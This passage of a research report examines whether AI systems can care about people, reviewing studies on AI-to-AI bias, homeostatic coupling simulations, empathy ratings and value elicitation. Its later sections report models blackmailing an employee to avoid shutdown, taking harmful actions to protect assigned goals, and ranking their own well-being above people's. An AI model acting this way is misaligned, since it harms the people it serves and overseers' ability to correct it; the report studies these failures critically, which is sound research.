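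Resembling humans can even give an AI reasons for hostility. Marks and colleagues point out that a human-like Assistant might believe that it deserves moral consideration and that people force it to work. A human character in that position would often be resentful, so the network might make the Assistant resentful too, whereas a less human-like system would not have that pattern to follow.

The fifth premise therefore fails as a general rule. Pretraining gives a network a huge range of characters, including some who would help a stranger and some who would rob him. If the persona selection model is right, whether the Assistant cares depends mostly on which characters post-training selects. Closeness to humans may still help, since many of these characters are caring. Marks and colleagues also want to add better AI characters to the range, and they see Claude's constitution partly as an attempt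 to create one. They cite work by Tice and colleagues, in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding more descriptions of harmful AI made it behave worse.

### Whether models favour other models

An assistant's own group, if it has one, might consist of other AI systems. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, looked for signs of this in models' choices. They started with human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, describe the same items. Each model then chose between a human description and a machine one, without being told who had written which, and saw every pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice for the text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how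 often the models and the research assistants chose the item with the machine's description.

| Description | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts, by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries, by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts, by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries, by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The comparison with people matters because GPT-4 may simply write good advertisements. If so, people should have liked them too, and in the product comparisons they clearly didn't. But only six people judged each type of item, and they could say they had no preference. Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary.

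Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first, which can hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first description 80 per cent of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine's text in 90 per cent of the remaining cases. Since each text comes first half the time, the model would pick the machine's text in only 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 per cent of all cases. Some of the models' figures may therefore be too low.

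The results don't tell us whether the models were siding with their own kind. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data to see whether each model liked its own writing best. Each result has the form

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *y*ᵢⱼ is how often model *j* chose text by model *i*. The average is *μ*, *a*ᵢ is how much every model likes *i*'s text, *b*ⱼ is how much *j* likes machine text in general, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model is judging its own text and 0 otherwise, so *γ* is the extra preference for one's own writing. For products, models chose their own text 78.8 per cent of the time and other models' text 77.5 per cent, which makes *γ* 1.3 percentage points.

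Across all three types of item, *γ* was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. The models seem to have shared a preference for machine prose, with little or no extra preference for their own. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

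Later work on models that grade text is just as mixed. Żatuchin reports that Yang and colleagues had 20 models judge pairs of equally good answers, and that eight favoured their own answers while nine marked their own down. Some studies find that models favour other models from the same family by roughly 3 to 12 points.

Predictability may explain models' preference for model-written text more simply than loyalty does. Żatuchin cites a study by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to more predictable text, regardless of who wrote it. Model-written text tends to be predictable to other models, so it would score well even if they felt no kinship with its source. The preference could still harm people. If a hospital used a model to sort letters asking for earlier appointments, a patient's own rambling account of his pain might be ranked below a neat letter written by someone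 else's chatbot. Laurito and colleagues worry about this sort of disadvantage for people who can't pay for a good model or don't want to use one.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found a different bias, towards AI as a field. Eleven models answered questions about careers, studies, investments and start-ups with lists of five recommendations, and AI appeared in about 75 per cent of the lists. In another test, changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' predicted salary by about 10 per cent, although real salaries in matched jobs differed by under 3 per cent. The models may have learned this bias too from excited human writing about AI, in which case it has little to do with favouring machines over people.

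More direct evidence comes from experiments that tell a model which group the others belong to. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), 12 models gave in to a majority 13.3 per cent of the time when it had no label and 17.4 per cent when it was labelled as fellow AI systems, as opposed to humans. The increase was much larger in an experiment on people by Abrams and colleagues, in which conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent when the majority belonged to the participant's own group. An arbitrary group label raised the models' rate to 16.4 per cent, nearly as much as the AI label did. Most of the effect may therefore come from telling a model that it belongs to some group, rather than from any attachment to AI systems in particular.

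Going along with a group's answer is also very different from sacrificing someone's welfare for the group. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) raises the concern that very little information can trigger group bias in AI agents, and that this bias could extend to more serious dealings with people. If labels matter this much, a developer might tell the booking agent that it and the patients are on the same side, which could make it slightly favour the man with the stone. But a later instruction could just as easily put it on the side of the hospital's other software. People's loyalties can also shift when they are assigned to an arbitrary team, but the man's brother wouldn't stop driving him to hospital because someone had put them on different teams.

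## The argument that care requires a vulnerable body

Someone can understand another person's pain and count that person as one of their own, yet still have no reason to help. Several neuroscientists and AI researchers think a machine can't have a reason to help people until it has something of its own to lose.

### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) note that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without saying whose. A chess program's goal of winning belongs to its programmers, and the program is no worse off when it loses. A living thing has at least one goal of its own, which is to stay alive. It pursues this goal through homeostasis, keeping states such as temperature and energy within the range it can survive. Man and Damasio think that feelings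 express how well homeostasis is working, and that a machine with a similar process might come to care about what it does.

Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains why Man and Damasio think today's robots have no feelings. People keep them charged and repaired, so the robots never need a signal that something is wrong. Man and Damasio suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors. A cut in the skin would then threaten what lies underneath, and the robot would have to notice the damage and repair it. Its basic goals would come from its own situation rather than from a programmer.

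This would give the robot a reason to look after itself, but not a reason to look after anyone else. Man and Damasio recognise this, and think a feeling robot wouldn't be dangerous provided it also had empathy, which they describe as "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". Their two rules for robots are to feel good and to feel empathy. Their proposal therefore combined a body that can be harmed with empathy from the start, and they didn't claim that having the body would produce the empathy.

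In 2023 they both joined Leonardo Christov-Moore and others in writing *Preventing antisocial robots*, which argues that an AI with only cognitive empathy will tend towards sociopathy. Crable's article from Damasio's university, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, gives an example similar to the hospital's booking agent. A program that schedules operations might start to favour patients whose insurance pays more over those who are most ill. Training the program to give sympathetic replies wouldn't solve this, since human sociopaths learn to give them too. Damasio asks for what this report calls coupling when he says that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

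### Giving a damn

The complaint that machines lack concern is older than language models. Orange Pill Wiki's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who died in 2010: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." According to Penguin's description of a book about his work, Haugeland thought that nothing could have a mind without giving a damn.

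Haugeland gave some of his reasons in an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). A thought can be about something only if it can get that thing right or wrong. Scientists take this risk when they hold theories that an experiment could contradict. A scientist whose results contradict her theory has to try to resolve the conflict, and occasionally has to give up the whole theory. Someone who didn't give a damn about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist. Haugeland added that people can refuse to follow a rule because they think it's wrong, whereas a computer has to run whichever program has the highest priority. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his ideas to AI and argues that real understanding requires care and responsibility. On this view, a model replying to the man with the stone wouldn't really understand his pain, because it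 doesn't matter to the model whether its reply is right.

Haugeland's argument supports the vulnerability proposals less than it might seem to. His scientist is troubled by a conflict between theory and observation, which does her body no harm. He did think that minds depend on bodies and practical skills, but his argument in the interview is about commitment. Someone would still have to show that only a thing that can starve or break can be committed. His point about programs also fits older software better than language models. Nobody writes a model's replies as a list of rules, and a post-trained model sometimes refuses what its user asks. Haugeland could answer that developers trained it to refuse, but parents and teachers trained the nurse, and few people think this makes her refusals less her own.

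### From vulnerability to regard for others

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, try to fill the gap that Man and Damasio left. They argue that regard for others can grow out of the conditions of having a body, so designers wouldn't have to impose it from outside.

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines. The robot's camera, motors and controlling computer are part of the same world as the stairs and the wet floor. The robot is vulnerable in the sense that this world can damage it, and damage makes it worse at avoiding further damage. Most simulated agents have very little vulnerability, because they can lose points but their sight can't be blurred or their grip weakened.

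The robot is also mortal, meaning that it can end up in a state where nothing it does has any effect. Christov-Moore and colleagues mean a state with no reset, unlike the death of a computer game character, which the program can reverse. An agent with a body drifts towards such states if it does nothing, because batteries run down and joints wear out. To last, it needs a homeostatic drive that keeps variables such as charge and temperature within range.

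Reacting to each shortage as it comes is a poor way to survive in an unpredictable world, so the paper argues that an agent that lasts will also seek empowerment, which is the influence its actions have over its own future. When chance plays no part, empowerment equals log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of different situations the agent can bring about within a given time. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits. If someone locks four of the rooms, it has 2 bits. A robot with a flat battery stays where it is whatever it tries, so *n* is 1 and its empowerment is 0. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid dying, as well as situations that leave it with few options.

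Christov-Moore and colleagues describe two ways the robot could develop regard for others. First, other agents can add to its options or reduce them. A nurse can unlock a door or free a stuck wheel, so the robot is better off if she stays able to act. Second, they suggest that the robot may treat a reliable partner as part of itself and protect her accordingly. A robot doesn't control its own parts perfectly and has to learn which things it can rely on, and a colleague who always steadies the trolley may be as predictable as its own arm. They compare this with how social animals quickly identify with others who move in time with them.

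The steps up to empowerment are plausible, but the step from there to regard for others is much weaker. A robot that protects the nurse only because she can free its wheels doesn't care about her. The man with the kidney stone can do nothing for the robot, and he is doubled up, unpredictable and blocking its path. An agent that valued people for the options they gave it would value him least just when he needed the most help. The argument about the self avoids part of this problem, because people look after their arms without asking what use they are. But under that argument the robot would still favour reliable, well-coordinated partners over a man in agony.

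Another hope in the paper is that mortal agents will learn to be careful about anything irreversible, but it defines final states from the agent's own point of view. The man's death would be final for him but would leave the robot's options mostly unchanged.

Solitary animals such as tigers raise another problem, because they are as vulnerable and mortal as social animals such as monkeys. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that living alone may be a local optimum, meaning that a species would do better by cooperating but can't get there by small improvements. That could be true, but it also means that vulnerable, mortal creatures can go millions of years without acquiring much regard for others.

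As evidence, the paper cites a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move about more, although nobody had given it the goal of helping. The agent's aim was to make its future as varied as possible, and its representation of the future included the pet's states, so the pet's movements presumably added to that variety. This gave the agent a reason to increase the pet's mobility but not to protect its welfare, so opening a gate onto a busy road might have counted as an improvement.

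### How an agent earns reward by meeting needs

Christov-Moore and colleagues treat a different set of simulations as the most direct evidence about care. These come from Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. (Man is the same researcher who wrote the 2019 proposal with Damasio.)

The simulations use homeostatic reinforcement learning. The agent has an internal state, such as its energy level, and a set point where that state ought to be. Its drive, *D*, measures how far the state is from the set point, so it represents unmet need. The agent earns reward by reducing it:

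*r* = *b*(*D* now − *D* next)

Here *b* is a positive constant. An agent earns reward when it eats while hungry, because eating lowers its drive, and it loses reward as it grows hungrier.

The simplest simulation imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. One agent, the giver, can either eat the food or pass it to a partner that can't do anything. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, and only food restores it. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the program ends the episode and starts again.

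Yoshida and Man coupled some givers to their partners by changing what counted as the giver's drive:

*D* = *D* own + 0.5 × *D* partner

Suppose the giver has no need of its own, and passing food lowers the partner's need from 1 to 0. Without coupling, the giver's drive stays at 0, so it gets no reward. With coupling, its drive falls from 0.5 to 0, so it gets a reward of 0.5*b*.

In the actual simulation, passing food also carries a risk, because the giver's energy may fall while it isn't eating. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. A well-fed giver that passes its food has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, an expected loss of about 0.3*b*. If the partner is hungry, the food reduces its drive by about 2.9, and a coupled giver is credited with half of that, or about 1.5*b*. So an uncoupled giver can expect to lose about 0.3*b* by passing, while a coupled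 one can expect to gain about 1.2*b*. An appendix to the study confirms that an uncoupled giver always does best by eating, whatever state the partner is in.

### Observing need and being coupled to it

Yoshida and Man trained four kinds of giver, which differed in whether they could observe the partner's energy and whether the partner's need counted in their own drive.

| Condition | Observes partner's need | Coupled to partner's need | What the giver learned |
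|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Did no better |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food more often when the partner was low |

Only the coupled givers kept both agents going for long. Observing the partner's need never produced helping by itself, but it made coupled givers' help better targeted. A coupled giver that can't see what its partner needs may try to help but do the wrong thing.

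The pattern was the same in two larger worlds. In one, the giver fetched food from one end of a row of five positions and carried it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around a field, gathered food and could pass it to each other. An agent whose energy fell too low or who had an accident couldn't move until its partner fed it. Each agent might therefore need the other's help later, but the uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help.

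In those simulations, the giver either received the partner's energy level as an input or was coupled to the true value. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, an expanded version of the study, Yoshida and Man (2025) made the giver infer the partner's energy from its outward expression, a list of five numbers that served as a kind of face. The same rule produced both agents' expressions from their energy. The giver learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner. It used its likeness to the partner as a template, much as the perception-action account describes.

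On the row of five positions, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the giver could read its partner but wasn't coupled to it. They lasted more than 2,000 steps when the giver was coupled and had learned to read expressions, and between about 1,100 and 1,600 when it was coupled but hadn't learned. The last result surprised Yoshida and Man. Likeness helped the coupled givers by improving their understanding, and a language model may be able to get some of that understanding from text.

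### A version small enough to inspect

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the result in a much smaller system that doesn't learn. The system predicts its own internal state after each possible series of actions and picks the series with the best predicted state. In a one-step choice with the giver's energy at 0.55 and the partner's at 0.20, the system switched from eating to passing once the weight on the partner's distress reached about 0.91. Passing left the giver with less energy (0.54 instead of 0.79) and the partner with more (0.44 instead of 0.19).

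Sanyal then switched off only the coupling, and the helping stopped. It also stopped when the coupling carried a false reading of the partner's energy. The helping continued after a sham operation that changed nothing important. The coupling therefore caused the helping in this system.

The uncoupled agents' failure to help is less informative. As Sanyal acknowledges, setting the coupling to zero removed the only path by which the partner's state could affect the system's choice, so the system couldn't have helped whatever information it had. Yoshida and Man's first simulation is similar, since its reward made eating the best choice in every situation. It follows almost directly from the formula that an agent rewarded only for meeting its own needs won't give food away without getting something in return. A language model with a considerate persona has been trained on different material and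 with different rewards, so observing distress might lead it to help even though it didn't lead these agents to.

### What the body contributes

These simulations make trouble for the view that they are supposed to support. All the agents had needs, and only the coupled ones helped. In this respect the uncoupled ones resemble people with psychopathy. Writing out the reward of a coupled giver shows where the helping comes from:

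*r* = *b*(*D* own now − *D* own next) + 0.5*b*(*D* partner now − *D* partner next)

The reward for meeting the giver's own need and the reward for meeting the partner's need are added together, so a designer could keep either one and delete the other. If the designer deleted the giver's own need, the giver would still earn 0.5*b* when it lowered the partner's need from 1 to 0, and it would no longer risk anything by giving food away. It should help at least as readily as before, although it can't go hungry. Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal tested such an agent, but based on the formula, it would very likely learn to help in the food-sharing task.

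Most of the agents weren't very vulnerable. In the sharing task and on the row of positions, a hungry agent could act just as well as a fed one until the episode ended. Low energy stopped an agent from moving only in the field. Only coupled agents learned to help, and they did so in all three worlds, so vulnerability made no visible difference to whether agents helped.

If coupling produces care, developers might be able to train coupling into a system without a body. They could make the booking agent's reward depend partly on how much pain patients are in while they wait. The agent would then have a reason to give the man an earlier appointment, but whether it acted well on that reason would also depend on how accurately it judged his pain.

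Christov-Moore and colleagues read the simulations differently, saying that extending the boundaries of the self to include others appears to help care emerge. But the agents didn't extend their own boundaries; Yoshida and Man wrote the partner's need into the giver's drive and chose the weight of 0.5. They imposed a value from outside, which Christov-Moore and colleagues hoped to make unnecessary. The appendix on the uncoupled giver is more direct evidence against their argument, because the two agents face the same hunger and the same deadline, and the giver's best policy is still to eat everything. Yoshida and Man conclude that prosocial behaviour needs some motivation beyond each individual's homeostasis.

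### Whether the simulations were a fair test

Christov-Moore and colleagues could reasonably answer that their argument applies to agents that depend on one another over long periods, which the simulations hardly tested. In the sharing task and on the row, the partner could never do anything for the giver. The field was a better test, because each agent might need rescuing. But an agent there would have an accident only about once in every 2,000 steps, and its training discounted future rewards by 1 per cent per step. A reward 100 steps away therefore counted for about 37 per cent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004 per cent. This gave the agent almost no reason to keep a possible rescuer alive. Death also wasn't final, since the program started a new episode, and the reward formula contains no penalty for dying.

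So an agent that looked further ahead might learn to feed its partner without any coupling. That alone wouldn't show whether it cared about the partner or was only looking after a useful one. Researchers could test this by including some partners with permanent injuries, who could never return the favour, and making sure that the agent could tell which they were. If it kept feeding them, shared constraints would have produced something close to care. If it let them starve, shared constraints would have produced only trade, which gives an agent no reason to help the man with the kidney stone, because he has nothing to offer in return.

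### Whether coupling is only a number

Defenders of vulnerability can also reply more generally that coupling to a need the agent doesn't have is only a number set by designers. In their view, a program without needs can lower a variable called "the patient's pain", but nothing is at stake for it, and the variable could just as well count paperclips. An agent with needs already has something that matters to it, and coupling connects the patient's pain to that.

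Sanyal's system gives this reply some support. The partner's distress counts toward the giver's own measure of how far it is from its set point, rather than acting as a separate bonus. The system works out its other internal states from that measure, so a partner's need could affect everything that the giver's own need affects. In the one-step task, however, the extra machinery had little effect, and the part that lets internal states persist contributed nothing to the choice between eating and passing.

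The reply is weaker than it looks, because the giver's own hunger was also a number that designers set. Defenders can say that this is a fault of simulations and that a real battery would be different, but a phone has a real battery and does nothing to stop it running flat. For a battery to matter to a machine, someone has to build a drive to keep it charged and decide how strong that drive should be. Damasio's own design, as Crable describes it, would give an AI internal variables that represent its health. Undesired actions would upset these variables and good actions would steady them, so designers would presumably also have to decide which actions were good.

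It also doesn't seem to matter that the level of concern is set from outside. Evolution and upbringing determined how much the brother minds the man's pain, and nobody thinks less of the brother for that.

Defenders could argue that bodily needs correct errors. An animal that misreads its own hunger grows weak, so it has to stay roughly accurate about hunger. The booking agent has no such check, and could lower its "patient's pain" variable by recording the man's agony as mild discomfort. This is a serious problem for trained coupling, but giving the agent a body wouldn't solve it. If a robot misjudges the man's pain, he suffers, but the robot's battery is unaffected. The robot's needs would keep it accurate about itself, but its link to him would be as easy to corrupt as before. Sanyal's agent was just as vulnerable after the coupling was gone, yet it went back to eating the food.

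The reply is strongest on sacrifice, because an agent with nothing to lose can't sacrifice anything. But the loss doesn't have to be bodily. The booking agent gives up part of its score when it moves the man's appointment forward. Defenders may object that the agent feels nothing when it loses points. That may well be true, but the objection is about feeling, and the man gets the appointment whether or not the agent feels the loss.

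### Needs as a source of rivalry

Giving a machine needs also gives it a reason to compete with people. Suppose both of Yoshida and Man's agents are hungry and only one meal is left. A coupled giver earns about 2.9*b* by eating it and half as much by passing it on, so it eats. A giver with the same coupling but no needs of its own would pass the meal on.

Coupling can fail to produce helping when conditions are hard. In a longer task in Sanyal's work, the giver had to fetch the food and carry it past a hazard. When staying alive took little energy, a weight of 0.25 was enough to produce helping. When living and moving used more energy, the giver never helped, even at a weight of 1. This may be partly because the task had a time limit and helping was no longer feasible.

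Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may restrict others to gain options for themselves, but argue that this often backfires in the long run because it leaves everyone more exposed. This argument is reasonable when the parties need each other. But if a hospital loses power and the generator can run either the ventilators or the robots' chargers, the robots and the patients are rivals for the electricity. An AI that could maintain itself would also need people less as it became more capable and more dangerous, so it would have less reason to cooperate.

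They also admit that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. But they think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities. The simulations give little reason to expect this from vulnerability alone, since agents that had needs but no coupling let their partners starve. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown for bad behaviour could lead it to hide what it does, and a stronger drive to survive would presumably give it more reason to hide. Pain-like states are no safeguard either, because the language models in the button experiments chose harmful options far more often when researchers steered them towards pain.

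Engineers may still want to build such drives into robots for practical reasons, such as keeping a robot from running out of power while it delivers a patient's morphine. If they do, they would need to decide how much weight the robot should give the patient's needs relative to its own, because having needs won't make the robot put the patient first.

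## Whether models act on concern when it is costly

A model with no needs of its own might still put a patient first. Testing this means observing what it does when helping requires a sacrifice, when no one has prompted it to help, or when the situation is unfamiliar. Kind words are the weakest evidence, because a model gives up nothing to write them. Questionnaires and hypothetical choices are only slightly stronger evidence. The strongest evidence so far comes from simulations in which a model can spare someone only by giving up its goal or its own continued operation.

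### Sympathetic replies

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, collected replies to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. GPT-4 wrote some and people wrote the others. In four experiments, 556 raters read the replies in pairs, one by GPT-4 and one by a person, and rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5.

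| Raters | Human writers | GPT-4's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | The five most compassionate of ten online participants | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 197 | The same five | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 247 | Five trained crisis-line volunteers | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 58 | Crisis-line volunteers, with every reply labelled | 3.91 | 3.41 |

The gap in the first experiment was 0.73 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. GPT-4's advantage was greater for bad experiences than for good ones. Telling raters which replies came from an AI shrank the advantage over the crisis-line volunteers from 0.83 to 0.38 points.

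The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* covers eight studies that measured empathy in medical advice. Raters generally found the models' replies at least as empathetic as doctors'. In one study, clinicians judged 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to questions from an online forum to be empathetic, compared with 5 per cent of the doctors' answers. Another study found no significant difference.

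The man with the kidney stone would probably get a kinder message from a model than from a busy doctor. But this tells us little about concern, because the two don't pay the same price for kindness. As Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out, empathy takes effort, and health workers sometimes hold it back to avoid burning out. If the nurse writes the man a long, thoughtful letter after a double shift, the letter is evidence that she gave up part of her evening. A model needs about as much computation for a cold sentence as for a warm one of the same length, and post-training has usually rewarded the warm one. (The raters were also onlookers. People who are actually in distress might judge the replies differently.)

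A model's tone can also change with a single instruction. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and 530 people write relationship advice. An extra instruction to sound human, given to some of the writers, raised readers' ratings of how human GPT-4's texts seemed by 39 per cent but had almost no effect on ratings of the people's texts. Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish understanding and sharing feelings from a motivational part of empathy, the willingness to give time or other resources for someone's well-being. That willingness is close to what this report calls care, and ratings of a text can't measure it.

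### Empathy questionnaires

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave 11 models psychological tests written for people. In the three tests of cognitive empathy, the models had to work out what someone would feel in a given situation, recognise emotions from pictures of eyes, and explain stories about misunderstandings, bluffs, white lies and persuasion. The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire measured affective empathy through questions about how often the respondent has certain feelings about other people. The table shows the results for the three strongest models.

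| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (out of 4) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 |
| Emotions in situations (share correct) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Emotions in eyes (share correct) | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Toronto questionnaire | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | about 44.5 |

Williams and Rosman conclude that large models consistently beat people on cognitive empathy and fall well short on affective empathy. The claim about cognitive empathy is too strong. The human groups for the stories test were all children, and the figure of 2.51 comes from British eight-year-olds. Only GPT-4o clearly beat the psychology students on the test of emotions in situations, and two of the three models did much worse than people on the eyes test. The models seem to understand written descriptions of emotion about as well as educated adults, which fits the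 other evidence about what text conveys.

The second half depends on a questionnaire that makes little sense for a model. It assumes that the respondent has feelings, can observe them and can remember how often they occur. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the previous one, so it can't judge how often it gets upset when someone is treated badly. It can only give its assistant persona's answer, and developers could change that answer in post-training without changing how the model treats anyone.

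The scores are also strange. The questionnaire has 16 items, each worth 0 to 4 points, and half describe callous reactions, so the usual scoring reverses those. A respondent who answered "never" to everything would score 32. Five of the models scored 0, which under the usual scoring would mean they claimed every callous reaction and denied every kind one. More likely, the researchers counted refusals as zero or didn't reverse the callous items, since they describe the score simply as the sum of the answers. Either would make the comparison with the students meaningless.

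Williams and Rosman acknowledge that researchers doubt self-report scales measure the ability to share feelings, even in people. For a model, it would be more useful to turn a scale item into a situation. Researchers could present the model with an upset person and a reason not to help, instead of asking whether it feels an urge to help people who are upset.

### How models value people against other things

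Hypothetical choices at least force a model to rank people's welfare against something else. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. From many such answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how strongly the model favours it. The utility has an average *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

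P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ turns the difference into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If *x*'s average is higher by an amount equal to the square root, the model picks *x* about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and the largest almost never preferred *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* while also preferring *z* to *x*.

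To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity *N* of each and fitted a curve:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Suppose *a* is 1 for lives in both Japan and the United States, but *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, the model would value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, which is roughly the exchange rate they found for GPT-4o. The same method indicated that GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people. If asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

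Taken at face value, these exchange rates would be bad for the man with the stone. But the researchers inferred them by fitting curves to a large number of GPT-4o's one-letter answers, which had no consequences for anyone. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60 per cent of the time. The rankings therefore partly carry over to other answers, but saving an imaginary painting requires no sacrifice either.

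Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, apply a similar method to the kind of conflict that matters here. They studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They had it compare 14 goals by how bad it would be to lose them, and separately compare 18 harms by how serious they were. Then they paired every goal with every harm and asked the model whether it would do the harm to keep the goal. Its leaning towards harm, measured in log-odds, was approximately

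*D* = *α* + *β*₁ × (importance of the goal) − *β*₂ × (severity of the harm)

This formula explained 56 per cent of the variation in pairs the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Severity alone explained 30 per cent. The severity of a harm therefore influenced the model's choice even when avoiding the harm meant losing the goal. This counts against the idea that the model's knowledge of harm has no effect on such choices, though a sufficiently important goal could outweigh the harm.

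### Saying and doing

Jaipersaud and Creager then put 94 of these conflicts into short fictional scenarios and varied only whether the model described its next action in a sentence or issued a command to a software tool. In another version, the model worked as an agent and first had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox.

| Form of response | Harmful action | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
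| Describing its next action | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Issuing a command | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Searching a mailbox, then acting | 3% | 13% | 84% |

The model refused much less often when it had to issue a command than when it only described what it would do. A hospital that asked its booking agent how it would treat a patient in agony could therefore get a misleadingly reassuring answer. The 3 per cent in the bottom row is also misleading, because the model refused no more often there than when it issued a command, and most runs ended before it had either done the harm or refused. A more capable model would find the facts more reliably, so it might do more harm in the same test.

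These results come from a single, fairly old model. In a simpler version, where the model first picked an option and then issued a command, its actions matched its choices almost perfectly. The gap is a good reason to test actions directly, but it doesn't show that models generally do the opposite of what they say.

### Sparing someone or keeping the job

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, in which AI agents harm the people they work for. The researchers gave models from several companies a goal and access to a simulated workplace. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and could try to prevent this by blackmailing an employee. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a public summary of later work, some models resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time.

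This result shows that a model that writes kindly to users could treat a person as an obstacle once his welfare conflicted with its goal or its survival. It doesn't mean that deployed models would often do so, because the researchers had looked for a scenario in which the models failed. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said that the exercise was meant to produce results vivid enough for policymakers to take the risk seriously.

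In their technical report, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude misbehaved. They think the main cause was that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when the model had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it fell back on how AIs tend to behave in its pretraining text, especially in science fiction. Claude also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Concern for the victim shouldn't depend on the AI's name, so Claude's restraint seems to have come partly from playing a character called Claude.

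Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22 per cent of runs across three scenarios. Training it on thousands of examples in which an assistant behaved well in similar scenarios reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Training on a much smaller set of ordinary conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. This result is more impressive because the model was trained on advising other people but tested on its own actions with tools. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test.

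The model had no body before or after this training, so its lack of a body can't explain the change. However, a model might pass a familiar test without having become more considerate. After training on scenarios much like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

### When nobody mentions the victims

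In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe newer models in situations where the people at risk aren't the subject of the conversation. In one simulation, the founder of a failed company asks an agent on his laptop to help close it. The files show a suspicious payment he made to himself, which reduces what his investors will get back. He gives the agent a series of ordinary office tasks, some of which would hide the payment, and never asks it to consider the investors.

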